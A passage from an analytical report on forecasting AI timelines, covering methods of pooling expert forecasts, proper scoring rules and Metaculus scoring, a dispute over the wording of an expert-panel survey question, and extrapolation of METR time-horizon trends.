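where each *F* is a forecaster's cumulative distribution and *B* is the cumulative distribution of a beta variable with parameters α and β. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the linear pool unchanged, while setting both to 2 turns the five forecasters' 10.7% into 3.2%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of when something will happen, which have the same form as AI timelines. But the weights and parameters have to come from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of past events to learn from, and nobody has a past arrival of AGI.

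The theorem also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated, which is doubtful for forecasts of AI. *Forecast combinations* reports Hora's 2004 finding that when individuals are overconfident, the linear pool can be better calibrated than they are, because its added width makes up for the width they left out. Wherever growth ends up, at least one of the two economists will have missed by four standard deviations or more. Their forecasts can't both be wide enough, so narrowing the pool to a standard deviation of 1 seems unwise.

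Extremizing should push the combined forecast away from the event's probability before anyone saw evidence. In the example with two clues, that probability was 50%. Suppose instead that it is 2%, and that independent evidence takes each of two forecasters to 10%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.4, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by both factors gives a probability of 38%. Every averaging method gives 10%, and squaring the odds to move away from 50% gives 1.2%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

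A forecaster could instead extremize away from the starting chance. When a question resembles many earlier ones, the base rate supplies it. But for AGI or growth above 10%, people disagree about the starting chance almost as much as about the forecast. Extremizing away from 50% then assumes that anyone who says 10% has seen evidence against fast progress, when they may have started lower and seen evidence for it.

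### The dispute over averaging odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds think that a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% may know something, and that the pooled forecast should reflect that. They also cite external Bayesianity, which means that updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. Suppose all five forecasters learn a fact that is three times as likely if growth will exceed 10% as if it won't. The geometric mean of odds rises from 3.6% to 10.2% in either order, but the linear pool gives 20% if the forecasters update first and 26% if their forecasts are pooled first.

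This argument is weaker than it looks, because keeping the forecasters' weights equal after the new fact ignores how well each of them predicted it. Forecasters who gave different chances to fast growth also differed in how strongly they expected the fact. The 40% forecaster expected it more than the 0.5% forecaster did, and so deserves more weight afterwards. If the weights change in proportion to how strongly each forecaster expected the fact, the linear pool gives 26% whether the forecasts are combined before or after the update.

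One advantage of the linear pool is that its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities forecasters gave to that event. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to AGI before 2030, 10% to the 2030s and 10% to later or never, and another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each period separately gives 40%, 10% and 40%, which adds up to only 90%. Forecasts are usually combined instead by logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each period and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The 2030s then get 15%, although both forecasters said 10%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that, with more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both avoids this dependence on the other outcomes and returns the shared forecast when everyone agrees on every outcome.

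Neyman and Roughgarden connect the choice of pooling method to the scoring rule. Someone who knows nothing about growth could copy one of the five forecasters at random. If forecasts are scored by squared error, reporting 10.7% beats copying at random by 0.023 on average, whether or not growth exceeds 10%, and no other report guarantees as large an improvement. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the geometric mean of odds, 3.6%, guarantees the largest improvement, 0.093.

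So a preference between the pools reflects a view about how much differences between small probabilities matter. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under a logarithmic score but almost the same under squared error. But the guarantee only compares a pool with picking one of these forecasters blindly, so it doesn't show which pool is closer to the truth.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* sides with the critics, using a simpler example. If one expert says 1%, another says 10% and you have no idea whom to trust, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The post calls this a bad answer and recommends the average, 5.5%. The average is surely right if exactly one expert has the correct model and each is equally likely to be the one, but this is much less clear if both are honestly summarizing partly separate evidence.

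### How Metaculus forms its community forecast

Metaculus publishes a weighted median of its users' forecasts, the point with half of the total weight on each side. According to Metaculus, it keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to exp(√*n*), so newer forecasts count more. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest ten hold about 43% of the total weight.

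The weighting can make a large difference when opinion is split. The weighted median is 10% if our five forecasters answered in the order 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40%, and 1% if they answered in the opposite order. Each person has less effect in a larger crowd, but a change in who is updating can still move the forecast even if nobody changes their mind. A median also doesn't show how fast the minority who expect rapid progress think it will be. In either order, the 40% forecaster could say 90% without changing the result.

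By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of the combined forecast. It also withdraws a user's forecast once it has stood for 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user renews it or changes the setting, so a forecast on a question open for 30 years can stand untouched for three. Until November 2024, the site also published a separate Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by their record. On questions that resolved in 2021, it did only slightly better than the community forecast, with a Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108.

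### What the resolved questions show

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or median of the probabilities, and an extremized version did best. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites this work as evidence that logarithmic pooling often beats linear pooling, even though linear pooling is far more common. An older experiment by Seaver (1978) found little difference between methods, but its 11 groups of four people gave probabilities between 5% and 95% on trivia questions, and the methods produce nearly the same results in that range.

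A larger though informal comparison covers 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, half of them with 78 or more forecasters. It gives these Brier scores:

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Same, extremized with power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Weighting forecasts by recency helped every method more than switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds did. The geometric mean of odds also beat the linear pool on the logarithmic score, but extremizing with a power of 2.5 made that score worse. A power of 1.5 later did better on recent questions. The best power seems to change as the crowd does. By one measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident soon afterwards, so a power that suits the earlier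 crowd would make the later crowd's combined forecast overconfident.

In the same comparison, the plain geometric mean of the probabilities, without the rescaling that makes "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, scored 0.114, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. Leaving out the rescaling always lowers the chance of "yes", which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. This result may not carry over to AGI forecasts, because nobody knows whether those forecasters have the same bias or the opposite one.

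For whole distributions, the evidence conflicts. Lichtendahl and his co-authors found support for quantile averaging in forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of American economists. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested it on 49 studies in which experts gave percentiles for uncertain quantities. Quantile averaging produced the narrowest distributions and lost accuracy. Cooke could reject the hypothesis that its percentiles were statistically accurate in 28 of the studies at the 5% level, and in 15 at the 0.1% level. Because quantile averaging removes disagreement, it should do well when the individual distributions are already wide enough and badly when the forecasters are overconfident. Economists predicting ordinary growth a year ahead also rarely disagree by anything like eight points.

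Do these results justify using the same methods for AI timelines? I doubt that they carry over far, and the report's readers should too.

The questions in these tests mostly resolved within months or a few years, and forecasters got regular feedback. Even on short-run questions about AI, the Metaculus community does much worse than usual. *metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports a Brier score of 0.210 for the community on AI questions and 0.127 on all questions. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

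Small probabilities are also hard to check. Across 100 independent questions like the one about growth above 10%, a pool that gives 3.6% predicts about four occurrences and one that gives 10.7% predicts about eleven, so the results would soon favour one of them. But the long-run questions about AI aren't independent. Whether AI can automate research would settle many of them at once, so a hundred such questions might provide little more evidence than one. The short-run results support giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, but they don't establish what exponent to use when extremizing a forecast of AGI.

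### When to keep the disagreement

Forecasters sometimes disagree only because of measurement error, like two people who measure the same table with imperfect rulers. Two forecasters may use the same trend and the same definition of AGI, but read slightly different growth rates off a noisy chart. Quantile averaging is then reasonable because it removes some of the error, while a linear pool would count their reading errors as uncertainty about the world.

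The two economists can't be in that position if they have stated their uncertainty honestly. With independent errors of 1 point each, the gap between their central estimates would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 8 would be almost impossible. More likely, they have different models. Perhaps the slow economist thinks physical bottlenecks will hold growth near its historical rate, and the fast economist thinks automated research will remove them. If one of them is right, growth will be near 2% or near 10%, rather than near the average of 6%.

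In that case the linear pool applies the law of total probability, and each model's weight is the probability that the model is correct. The pool multiplies each weight by the chance of fast growth under that model, then adds the results to get the overall chance of fast growth.

Keeping the disagreement also makes the combined forecast respond better as years pass without AGI. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, and another gives it 1%. The linear pool starts at 5.5% a year. After 20 years without AGI, the weight on the first forecaster has fallen from 50% to 13%, and the pool gives 2.2% for the next year. Taking the geometric mean of the yearly odds gives 3.2% every year, however long AGI takes to arrive.

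The choice of aggregation method can also change decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and saves 50 if growth exceeds 10%, so it is worth buying if the chance of such growth is above 2%. One expert puts that chance at 10% and the other at one in a million. If each is equally likely to have the right model, the chance is 5% and the precaution is worth buying. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.03%, so the second expert's confidence would be enough to prevent the purchase.

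Real groups usually contain both kinds of disagreement. One option is to sort forecasters by model, average out the noise within each group, and combine the groups with a linear pool. Suppose the forecasters who said 0.5%, 1% and 2% all expect bottlenecks, and those who said 10% and 40% both expect automated research. Taking the geometric mean of odds within each group gives 1.0% for the bottleneck group and 21% for the automation group. Weighting the groups by size gives a combined forecast of 9.2%.

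But the number of people who hold a model is a poor measure of the chance that it is right, especially if they all learned it from the same few papers. The combined chance of growth above 10% is 11% if the two models are equally likely to be right, and 3% if the automation model has a 10% chance of being right. Switching between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds gives nearly the same range, and no pooling formula determines which weight to use.

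## How forecasts with wide uncertainty are scored

A good record is one reason to give a forecaster's model more weight. A scoring rule is a formula that measures this record by comparing forecasts with what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under an improper rule, forecasters can get a better expected score by misreporting their beliefs, so readers can't assume the forecasts are sincere.

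The Forecasting Research Institute scores its expert panel's forecasts with three proper scoring rules: the Brier score for probabilities, a quantile score for percentiles and squared error for single numbers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

### Scoring a single event

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability *p*. Write *x* = 1 if the event happens and *x* = 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

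(*p* − *x*)²,

and lower is better. If the forecaster's real belief is *q*, their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best only by reporting their true beliefs.

The log score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and higher is better. Its expected value is

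*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it. The peak is therefore at *p* = *q*.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has probability *q* then expects a penalty of *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which is smallest at *p* = 0 whenever *q* is below 50%. Someone who thought fast progress had a 15% chance would do best by reporting 0%, and the record would not show that they considered it possible.

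The two proper rules differ most in how they treat extreme errors. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to dates and growth rates. If *F*(*y*) is the forecast chance of an outcome no higher than *y*, and the actual outcome is *x*, the score is

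CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*y*) − **1**(*x* ≤ *y*)]² d*y*,

where **1**(*x* ≤ *y*) is 1 if the outcome was no higher than *y* and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *y*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be *y* or lower?" Honesty minimizes the expected score at every threshold, so it minimizes the total, and the CRPS is proper.

The CRPS of a date forecast is measured in years. If a forecast puts all its probability on one date, its CRPS is the number of years by which it missed. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 20 years and another is certain that it will arrive in exactly 10. If it arrives in 10 years, the certain forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the other scores 1.7. If it arrives in 4, the certain forecaster scores 6 and the other scores 3.5.

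The log score for a distribution is the logarithm of the probability density at the actual outcome, so it gives no credit for probability placed near that outcome. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the next 20 years gets the same log score whether AGI arrives in year 1 or year 10. Their continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, is 5.7 for year 1 and 1.7 for year 10.

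### How the score determines the right central estimate

Many contests and surveys ask for one number, and the scoring rule determines which number an honest forecaster should give. Under the quantile score, for example, a forecaster who reports *r* as their value for percentile *u* receives a penalty of *u*(*x* − *r*) if the outcome *x* is higher than *r*, and (1 − *u*)(*r* − *x*) if it is lower.

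Raising the reported value *r* slightly reduces the penalty by *u* per unit when the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 − *u* per unit when the outcome is lower. The expected reduction and increase balance when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly *u*. At the 25th percentile, the penalty for an overestimate is three times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size. At the 50th, both penalties are half the absolute error, so a forecaster who wants to minimize expected absolute error should report the median.

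The expected squared error of a report *r* is the variance of the forecaster's distribution plus (*r* − mean)². A forecaster scored by squared error therefore does best by reporting the mean, while one offered a prize for naming the exact outcome does best by reporting the mode. The mean and mode are far apart in two earlier forecasts, the lognormal wait with a median of 12 years and the 85/15 mixture of ordinary and explosive growth.

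| Scoring rule | Best answer for the wait | Best answer for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 12 years | 2.5% |
| Squared error | 25 years | 4.4% |
| Prize for the exact year or rate | the third year | 2.5% |

A forecaster can give any of these three answers without changing their beliefs. An organizer who asks for "your best guess" without naming the scoring rule will receive a mixture of all three, and the forecasts will differ partly because forecasters read the question differently.

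### The worse forecaster usually scores better

Suppose fast progress has a true chance of 15%. Forecaster A says 15% and forecaster B says 2%.

| Score | If progress is fast | If it isn't | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, log | −1.90 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| B, log | −3.91 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| A, Brier | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| B, Brier | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.1444 |

A has the better expected score under both rules, as it must if the rules are proper. But there is an 85% chance that progress isn't fast, in which case B scores better. Anyone comparing the two records afterward will most likely conclude that B was the better forecaster and that A was alarmist.

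B's lead is only weak evidence for B's view over A's. B gave the uneventful outcome a 98% chance and A gave it 85%, a ratio of 1.15, so a reader who began with even odds between them should move to about 54% for B. If progress turned out to be fast, the same reader should favour A by 7.5 to 1. The gap between two log scores is always the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities given to the actual outcome, so a reader who looks at the size of the gap and not just the ranking avoids most of the mistake of reading too much into B's lead.

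More questions would help if they were independent. B's chance of having the better total log score would fall from 85% with one question like this to 18% with 20, 5% with 50 and 0.5% with 100.

But many long-run questions about AI depend on whether AI can automate research. If 100 such questions either all come out fast or none do, B is still ahead 85% of the time.

The link doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose automated research has a 15% chance of happening. If each question has an 80% chance of a fast answer with it and about a 3.5% chance without it, the overall chance for each question is still 15%. B then has the better total log score about 80% of the time, even with 100 questions. In general, if every pair among *n* questions has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent questions. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.5, that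 is about two independent questions.

A long list of resolved AI questions from one quiet period should therefore get much less weight than its length suggests. Questions whose answers depend on different things are more informative. So are questions about intermediate steps, on which A and B would disagree before the main event.

Prizes can make the problem worse. Murphy and colleagues warn that a proper scoring rule may stop encouraging honesty when payment isn't proportional to the score, because large prizes for the top performers can tempt people into extreme forecasts. Suppose B also believes 15% but wants to beat A to a single prize. If B reports any lower number, B wins if the event doesn't happen, which B thinks is 85% likely. B therefore accepts a lower expected score for a better chance at the prize.

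### Scoring forecasts of extreme outcomes

After a surprising event, people tend to look for whoever predicted it. Suppose 100 unrelated technologies each have a 15% chance of a breakthrough within five years. Forecaster A says 15% for each one, and forecaster C says 90%. If 15 breakthroughs happen and a journalist checks only those, C has an average Brier score of 0.01 and A has 0.72, where lower is better. Across all 100 technologies, C has 0.69 and A has 0.13.

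If people judge forecasters only on extreme outcomes, the best strategy is to exaggerate the chance of extremes. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and his co-authors call this the forecaster's dilemma. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent it, because selecting cases by their outcome makes the rule improper. Suppose an evaluator uses the log score but counts only the years in which growth exceeded 10%. A forecaster then does best by removing everything below 10% from their distribution and rescaling the rest, as if explosive growth were certain.

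An evaluator who cares about the tail can use a threshold-weighted score instead:

∫ *w*(*y*) [*F*(*y*) − **1**(*x* ≤ *y*)]² d*y*.

The weight *w* depends on the threshold *y*, not on the outcome *x*. If it is 1 for growth rates between 10% and 20% and 0 elsewhere, how well people predict ordinary growth doesn't affect the score. But every year is still scored. In a year of 2% growth, someone who had put a 90% chance on growth above 20% gets a penalty of 8.1, while someone who had put 15% on it gets about 0.2. The weighted score is proper for the part of the distribution it covers. It can't make up for a shortage of extreme events, so B would still beat A in most years.

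A survey may also fail to collect the part of the distribution that matters. On most questions about quantities, the institute's panel gives only 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Suppose two panellists both put those at 2%, 2.5% and 3% growth, but one gives growth above 10% a 1% chance and the other gives it 20%. They will get identical scores whatever happens. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's percentiles to estimate the rest of the distribution, and caution that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

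### Open-ended dates and early resolutions

Dates are hard to score because the range has no natural end. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, and it never does. At every late date the CRPS adds a penalty of about 0.64 per year, so the total is infinite. The usual solution is to stop the integral at a fixed date, say 2060. This is also a threshold-weighted score, and it stays proper for dates up to 2060. But it treats 2061, 2500 and "never" as the same outcome, so it doesn't distinguish a moderately slow forecast from a sceptical one.

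A different error comes from scoring questions before they can resolve "no". The question "Will AI do this by 2040?" can resolve "yes" in any year, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a 30% chance of "yes", and ten have resolved by 2030, all "yes". On those ten, a forecaster who gave every question 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, and a well-calibrated one who gave every question 30% has 0.49. If 30 of the 100 have come true by the end of 2040, the first forecaster's score over all 100 will be 0.57 and the second's will be 0.21, where lower is better.

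Evaluators can score a forecast on any deadline that has passed, whether or not the predicted event happened by then. In 2030, for example, they can compare each forecaster's stated probability of arrival by 2028 with what happened. This requires a probability for each date, so a median alone isn't enough.

### How Metaculus scores its users

Metaculus bases its current scores on the logarithm. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads the probability evenly over the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question it is

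100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the user gave to the actual outcome. Saying 50% earns 0, and a confident correct answer earns almost 100. In the example with a 15% chance of fast progress, A would expect to earn 39 points and B 13. If progress isn't fast, A earns 77 and B earns 97.

The Peer score compares a user with everyone else who forecast the same question. It is based on the average difference between the user's log score and the others', so a positive number means the user did better than the average forecaster. This is useful when questions vary in difficulty, because a hard question lowers everybody's log score.

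For dates and quantities, both scores use the probability density at the outcome. If the outcome falls beyond an open-ended range, they use the total probability the user placed there. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. This prevents infinite penalties, but it also means the scores can't distinguish someone who gives fast progress a one in a thousand chance from someone who gives it one in a million.

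Users can update their forecasts, so Metaculus averages the scores over time. It divides by the planned lifetime of the question, even if the question resolves early. Dividing by the actual lifetime would encourage users to exaggerate the chance of outcomes that resolve the question early. Suppose a one-year question has a 15% chance of "yes", and a "yes" would always come after one month. If the average covered only the days until resolution, each day's forecast would count twelve times as much in the "yes" case as in the "no" case. A user forecasting on the first day would then get the best expected log score by saying 68%. Dividing by the planned year gives each day's forecast the same weight in both cases, so the best forecast is 15%.

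### Questions that nobody can check for decades

Some questions won't resolve within a forecaster's career, and others may never have an agreed answer. Reciprocal scoring handles both by scoring forecasters against each other's forecasts. An organizer might divide people into two groups and ask everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions score better, and the organizer can calculate the scores as soon as both groups have answered.

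Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters seeing the other group as competent and about as well informed as they are. If they do, a careful estimate of the truth is also a good prediction of the other group's median. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and others that found that pooled expert forecasts of a similar form turned out to be accurate. Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring among the methods the institute may use on its panel.

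Reciprocal scoring can hide minority views because it rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 40% chance but expects the other group's median to be 5%. They will get the best score by saying 5%. If a quarter of each group is in this position, the published forecasts could all be close to 5%, and readers wouldn't learn that a quarter of the forecasters thought fast progress was much more likely.

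Organizers can instead ask forecasters to predict what a panel will say at a later date. Where no reliable data will exist, the institute plans to ask its panellists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. Forecasters have to wait for their scores, but the method allows questions about outcomes that no statistical agency measures. One such question led to a widely repeated error.

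### The panel's scenario question

In its first survey, in mid-2025, the institute described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. With moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans in most fields, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks.

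The survey then asked what percentage of panellists would choose, at the end of 2030, each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, described the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree on whether or not it has, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might answer 100%.

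The writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had run together:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey question was about the share, but the report described it in a footnote as a question about the panel's choice and presented the results in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

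Even for someone who reasons perfectly, the probability that progress is rapid can differ a lot from the probability that a panel will choose "rapid". In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

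The best answer for the share of votes depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the expert expects 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. (The post gives the second figure as 13, but its totals fit 11.) The mean is about 20 votes, or 35% of the panel, and the median is 11 votes, or 19%. The institute scores such questions by squared error, which the mean minimizes in expectation, so the expert should say 35%. As titotal points out, few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey.

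An expert who answers 23% might give "rapid" any chance of winning the vote from zero to nearly 69%. The upper limit comes from Markov's inequality. With three options, "rapid" needs more than a third of the votes to come first, and 23% divided by a third is 69%. The three sets of beliefs below all lead to an answer of 23%.

| What the expert believes about the vote in 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
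|---|---|---|
| The share will be close to 23%, with a standard deviation of 3 points | 23% | under 0.03% |
| Either everyone will choose "rapid" (23% chance) or nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| "Rapid" will narrowly lead with 34% (68% chance) or get no votes | 23% | 68% |

The near-zero case is plausible. Someone could be sure progress will be moderate and still expect the panel to disagree about what to call it, because people already disagree about the present. In the discussion under Bouchard's post, one of the report's authors mentioned respondents who thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's post, put the chance of reaching even that scenario by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%.

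The author who replied to Bouchard agreed that the report should describe "rapid" as the best match among three options, since the question did not offer "none of these" as an answer. But the author defended presenting the answers as probabilities, because this wording let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer and relied on the judgement of the panel as a whole.

Karger, who is also an author of the report, gave titotal another reason. If a stubborn panellist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, asking him what his peers will say separates his own view from the panel's and gives researchers an answer they can score. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence.

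titotal accepted that scoreable questions are valuable and that the other findings could stand. But a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecaster who says 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it, or might think that the panel will answer at random.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, although copies of the first version still have the original wording.

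The corrected description doesn't change the answers people gave. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. If some people gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave a share of votes, the 23% is an average of different quantities. It doesn't establish that experts give rapid progress a 23% chance, or that they give it a lower one.

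Bouchard's original complaint was about the slow scenario, which includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus users didn't expect such robots until about 2032, so making this the lowest option may have led people to expect more progress. The author replied that a short question can't cover every possibility and that the survey had other questions with a wider range. Measuring the effect would require testing another version of the question, but wording can change answers enormously. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

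titotal recommends asking several questions instead of one. Panellists would give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps also the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress did turn out to be rapid. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AGI, described earlier, avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because panellists estimate how likely most of the panel is to agree. A panellist who answers 80% is giving the probability of a definite event, though the answer still depends on both what they expect from AI and how they expect the panel to judge it.

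## Forecasts built from measured trends

A forecaster can rely less on a panel's judgement by measuring AI's ability on a numerical scale and extending the trend to a stated level. This gives only a single date, so to get a distribution, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to the things that could make that date wrong.

Many recent forecasts of this kind extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate.

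### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks new models. METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

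On such a curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are

odds = (*H*/*t*)^*k*,

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of an employee's job, because the times come from contractors who start each task with little context. METR compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on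 the rest.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. The objection goes too far when applied to the claim that newer models can do harder software tasks than older ones, but it is a much better reason not to treat a 167-hour horizon as a month of somebody's work.

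METR has the least evidence about long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of an upper limit on its ability. METR now labels every estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

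### One series, several doubling times

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. The January 2026 update gives different rates for different starting dates.

| Period | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | not given |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

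The choice of tasks matters too. With the older task set, the last two rates were 165 and 109 days.

The 89-day estimate lies outside the interval for the trend since 2023. METR computes its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR used. They don't cover the choice of starting date, which makes a larger difference here.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR used stronger contractors on the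 harder tasks, which would change the slope.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to all of AI research assumes that the gap between judgement and coding will close.

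### From a doubling time to a distribution

One possible milestone is an AI that can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from a 16-hour horizon requires log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That takes about 300 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 440 days if it doubles every 131 days, and 700 days if it doubles every 207 days.

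These are days from the date when the horizon was 16 hours, and that date is uncertain. METR added its warning about 16 hours in May 2026, along with an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By November, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, using a general capability index instead of METR's tasks. If the 16-hour figure is off by a factor of two, the milestone date moves by one doubling time.

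The required reliability is also uncertain. A company might find an AI useful if it completed half of its month-long projects, or it might need 80%. If *k* is 1, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the higher standard adds two doublings.

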